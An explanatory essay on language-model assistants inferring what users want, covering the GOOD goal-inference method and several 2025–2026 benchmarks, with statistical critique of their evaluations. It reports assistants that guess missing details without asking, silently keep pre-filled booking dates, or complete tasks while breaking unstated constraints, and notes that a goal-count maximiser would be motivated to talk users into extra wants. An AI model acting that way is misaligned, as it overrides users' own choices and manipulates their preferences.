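Counting satisfied goals treats them all as equally important. Suppose a shopper with a dairy allergy wants a dairy-free vanilla cake for 12. A vanilla cake for 12 that contains milk satisfies two of the three goals, and so does a dairy-free vanilla cake for six. An assistant that maximised the count would also have a reason to talk the shopper into wanting sprinkles and candles, since each would be another goal to satisfy. Designers could weight the goals instead, but they would then have to choose the weights.

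The game's space of possible goals is still fixed in one sense, because it is the set of all goals that language can express. A prior could in principle give every sentence a positive probability, but exact inference over that space is intractable. Ma and colleagues therefore propose an approximate method, and they do not claim that it is optimal or that it converges.

### How the method works

They call the method GOOD, short for "goals from open-ended dialogue". It uses language models at every step.

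1. The list starts with a placeholder that stands for any goal not yet on it, much like a catch-all hypothesis.
2. A model reads the conversation and proposes a few new sets of goals, each with at most eight items. It can include goals that the person only implied.
3. A model deletes sets that are irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive. The method also removes sets that lose too many of the comparisons in the next step.
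4. A model compares pairs of sets and picks the one that better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If the two are equally likely, both get a smaller win; if they are equally unlikely, both get a smaller loss.
5. The method estimates how often each set would win, and treats the set as certain enough to act on if the estimate is high and precise.
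6. A model chooses what to do next. It can act on the sets that passed or ask the person about the others.

For step 5, a set with w win points and l loss points gets a Beta distribution with α = w + 1 and β = l + 1. Its mean and variance are

mean = α/(α + β), variance = αβ/((α + β)²(α + β + 1)).

In the main trials, a set passed if its mean was at least 0.85 and its variance at most 0.02. Three wins without a loss are enough, since they give a mean of 7/8 and a variance of about 0.012. A set with one loss needs eight wins. A simpler version of GOOD skips the comparisons and asks a model to pick the most likely set.

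The variance can fall without the person saying anything more, because every comparison comes from a model reading the same conversation, but the Beta distribution treats each one as separate evidence. If a shopper has said only "something nice for Sunday", three comparisons could still make the assistant confident about the cake. The win rate also depends on the other sets on the list, so a wrong set can score well against worse ones. For the same reason, a new set can change the relative standing of the old ones, which reverse Bayesianism would not allow. The placeholder and the "equally unlikely" answer guard against wrong sets scoring well, but only if the model detects that all its proposals are wrong.

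An earlier version was closer to Bayes' rule. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) had a language model play a person with each listed goal, and also a person with no stated goal, and measured how probable the user's actual words were in each role. Suppose the list contains cocoa and noodles, and the user asks for "something refreshing". Those words are more probable in the role with no stated goal, so the system proposes new goals. If there is still no listed goal that makes the words more probable than that role does, the assistant takes no action.

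This gives the catch-all a definite likelihood, which Shimony's version lacked, and makes the assistant cautious when the catch-all wins. In a test where the right answer was always on the list, adding the catch-all lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.2%, so it caused few false alarms. The catch-all is meant for cases where the right answer is missing, but the test did not measure how often it wins in those cases.

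### Trials in shopping, household robotics and coding

*Open-Universe Assistance Games*, the 2025 version of the work, covered shopping and a simulated household robot. The 2026 revision added two coding tasks: writing short programs and fixing reported faults in existing software. A language model played the users from written profiles, with instructions not to reveal their preferences too quickly. One profile describes Zoe, a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake. Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an assistant that used the full conversation and one that used only a summary of it. Language models judged the results.

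In every domain, at least one set-up of GOOD matched or beat both baselines on the task, at a modestly higher cost per exchange. Its conversations were also usually longer, which raised the total cost. But Ma and colleagues tried seven set-ups of GOOD, with different models and ranking methods, and only one of each baseline. If all nine were equally effective and their scores differed only by chance, one of GOOD's seven would come first 78% of the time. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, but the judges were told to treat a lack of visible goal tracking as a failure.

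The marking scheme for shopping can also give high scores to carts with serious mistakes. For Zoe, required ingredients count for 40% of the score, useful extras for 30% and the absence of forbidden items for 30%. A single forbidden item reduces the mark for that last part from 10 to 3. A cart with all the required ingredients and useful extras plus a bag of hazelnuts therefore scores 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10.

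Ma and colleagues checked the judges against people recruited online, using the shopping carts and four of the robot profiles. The average scores were as follows.

| Assistant | Shopping, people | Shopping, model judge | Robot, people | Robot, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD, pairwise ranking | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| GOOD, simple prompt | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

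People preferred both versions of GOOD in both domains, which is the best evidence in its favour. The check gives less reason to trust the model judge. The paper reports that the judge's scores correlate with people's at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot, but each correlation is calculated from only three averages. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.85 about 18% of the time. For the robot, the two versions of GOOD were 28 points apart when scored by the model judge but less than two points apart when scored by people. In the 2024 trials, people did not rate the method significantly higher than an assistant that used the full conversation.

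The raters compared the results with a written profile, so nobody judged whether GOOD had understood what they themselves wanted. *Humility by Design*, an article about Hadfield-Menell by his funder, Schmidt Sciences, describes people refining their plans during the team's experiments, but in the published trials language models took the role of those people.

### Ranking goals and finding them

Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking step by itself on 30 multiple-choice quiz questions. In one version, they worded each of the five possible answers four ways, giving 20 candidates, four of them right. Pairwise comparison chose a right answer every time. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability for each, produced a right answer between 56% and 63% of the time.

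In the other version, a model had to generate ten candidates from the question alone. Pairwise comparison, which had been perfect in the first version, was now right 33.3% of the time, no better than the baselines. Answering the question directly scored 36.7%, and answering a summary of it scored 33.3%. The other ranking methods scored between 27% and 34%.

This suggests that the difficulty has moved from ranking goals to proposing them. For each question,

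P(right answer chosen) = P(right answer proposed) × P(chosen if proposed).

A result of one third could mean that the model proposed the right answer a third of the time and always chose it, or that it proposed the right answer two thirds of the time and chose it in half of those cases. Ma and colleagues do not report how often the right answer was among the candidates, which would show which explanation is correct. The first seems likelier, because better ranking should have helped if right answers had often been available. All the methods did about equally well, perhaps because a model that can propose the right answer can usually recognise it too.

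With 30 questions, the true rate behind the 33.3% could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 51%. That is enough to show a real drop from 100%, but not whether GOOD is slightly better or worse than the baselines. Quiz questions also differ from goals in that people can give hints about their goals in conversation, which makes the goals easier to guess. But the answer to a quiz question may well be in the model's training data, while a stranger's private preference probably is not.

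### The language model as an implicit prior

GOOD can add any sentence to its list of goals, so its hypothesis space is open in form. In practice, it adds a goal only if the language model proposes it or it comes up in the conversation. The model's tendency to propose some goals and not others acts as an implicit prior, which in effect excludes any goal the model never proposes.

Unlikely goals are harder to infer with this kind of prior than with an ordinary one. Under Bayes' rule, enough evidence can make up for a small prior probability, but in GOOD, evidence cannot raise a goal's probability until the goal is on the list. Suppose each proposal has a one in 1,000 chance of being the right goal, and the model makes three proposals in each of 30 exchanges. The chance that it never proposes the right goal is 0.999⁹⁰, or 91%. In the 2024 version, the models always chose the most probable next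 word, so they could not make a proposal that needed a less probable one.

The person's remarks change what the model proposes, so this calculation is too pessimistic for goals that the conversation hints at. The danger is greatest for a goal that nothing in the conversation suggests.

People also consider only some of the possible goals when they guess what someone wants. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models people's guesses about someone's goal in a word game as a process of generating candidates and then filtering them with Bayes' rule. Different people's guesses overlapped by only 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best model's guesses overlapped with people's by 0.35. The paper attributes part of the shortfall to the model drawing its candidates from a source that reflected how often words occur in written text rather than how people guess in word games. A language model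 that proposes goals may likewise favour what people often write about over what its user wants.

Trials with simulated users are a weak test of this problem, because one language model has to guess the preferences of a person played by another. The marking schemes can also favour conventional guesses. One simulated shopper chooses food by tarot and intuition, but that shopper's marking scheme requires root vegetables, sage or a similar herb, whole grains and leafy greens, so a model that proposed a stereotypical spiritual dinner would score well.

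### When the person can name the missing goal

The person can tell the assistant which goal is missing. If the assistant has not thought of dairy, the shopper can mention it, and the assistant adds it to its list. This is an advantage over the robots that learned each missing feature from ten arm movements, and it needs no new sensor or training. It works as long as the person knows what they want, realises that the assistant does not know it, and says so in time.

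People may not know what they want until they see it. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests assistants with simulated users who form some of their preferences only during the conversation. For example, a shopper may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes until the assistant mentions a pair that has them, so no direct question could have revealed that preference earlier.

In the shopping trials, assistants scored between 0.71 and 0.84, out of 1, on preferences that users had but did not state at first. They scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on preferences that an option had to trigger, though the shopping scenarios included only about 35 triggered preferences, so those scores are imprecise. In the travel trials, the strongest model scored about 0.65 on triggered preferences and 0.88 on unstated ones. The gap may be smaller there because a traveller had about 14 options for each booking, while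 a shopper had more than a million products.

An assistant can partly solve this problem by showing people varied options, because search results can contain things its language model would never have proposed. But it cannot show every option, so it still has to guess which details might matter. *AcCoRD* also warns that real users are noisier than simulated ones.

The user may also not realise that the assistant has made a choice for them. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, describe a phone assistant that had to book a round trip without knowing the dates. It never treated the dates as the user's decision and kept the ones the app had filled in. A user who was not watching would have had no reason to object until the booking was made.

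### Whether assistants notice what they have not been told

*iPrefBench* measures this kind of failure directly. It has 130 tasks on a simulated phone, and the assistant can see a record of 3,051 of the user's past actions. The assistant can infer some missing details from the record, such as the user's usual restaurant, but has to ask about others, such as the size of tonight's party. Ning and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

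The tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that only the user could supply, but the assistants asked for help only 0.08 to 0.35 times per task. The best of them obtained 44% of those details. Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. When the assistants did ask, their questions were clear, so the problem was mainly that they failed to ask. Some recognised that a detail was missing and guessed anyway, while others did not notice that there was a choice to make.

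The assistants asked 2.3 times as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable, because an obstacle is easier to notice than an unstated wish. With the user's full history, one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, inferred preferences better but asked for only 21% of the necessary details, down from 34%. Giving an assistant more information about a person can therefore make it less likely to ask about what is missing.

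In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks and ran each version with five models and four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and tools. Nobody answered the assistants' questions. To estimate how the assistants would have done with answers, they replaced the result of each run in which an assistant asked a question with that assistant's average result under complete instructions.

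| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column suggests that assistants asked in roughly a third of the runs with a missing goal but in only about 4% of those with missing constraints. An assistant can tell when it lacks a goal, but when it lacks the constraints it sees a task it can finish, so it finishes it and breaks a rule that nobody has mentioned. A missing feature in an assistance game causes the same kind of failure. The zero is partly due to the test, which judged assistants by rules they had not seen and offered them tools that broke those rules.

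How often assistants asked questions depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete instruction, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. The rate also differs between models. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came halfway through, which is too late if an early action cannot be undone.

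*UserBench* (2025) found that some models could ask good questions but asked too few. Evidence from real use is more encouraging. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found its coding assistant, Claude Code, stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. But this is a count of pauses, and an assistant that pauses often may still miss a constraint that nobody has mentioned.

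### Making assistants ask

The simplest remedy is to tell the assistant to look for missing details before it starts. When Ning and colleagues added this step, Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 85% of the details that only the user could supply, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%, and it made about one unnecessary request per task, up from about one in every seven tasks. The extra requests may be worthwhile when booking a flight, but not when doing many small errands.

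Other attempts to improve assistants by prompting did less well. *AcCoRD* required assistants to decide before each action whether they were uncertain about the user's preferences. This made little consistent difference to the stronger models, and the weaker ones asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

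Training looks more promising. *CLEAT* (2026) trains a model to judge when a question is worth asking. The model asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions in one benchmark, and across vague and complete instructions it made the right decision about whether to ask 84% of the time.

Li and colleagues train the model with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which teaches the model to ask useful questions. The other rewards or penalises the decision to ask, depending on whether the request is labelled ambiguous or clear. Both rewards require someone to work out, before training, the correct answer and what the request leaves out. Training therefore uses gaps that the dataset's makers already knew about. The model may learn to ask about similar gaps, such as a missing date in an unfamiliar app, but the reward cannot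 teach it to ask about an omission that is also missing from the labels.
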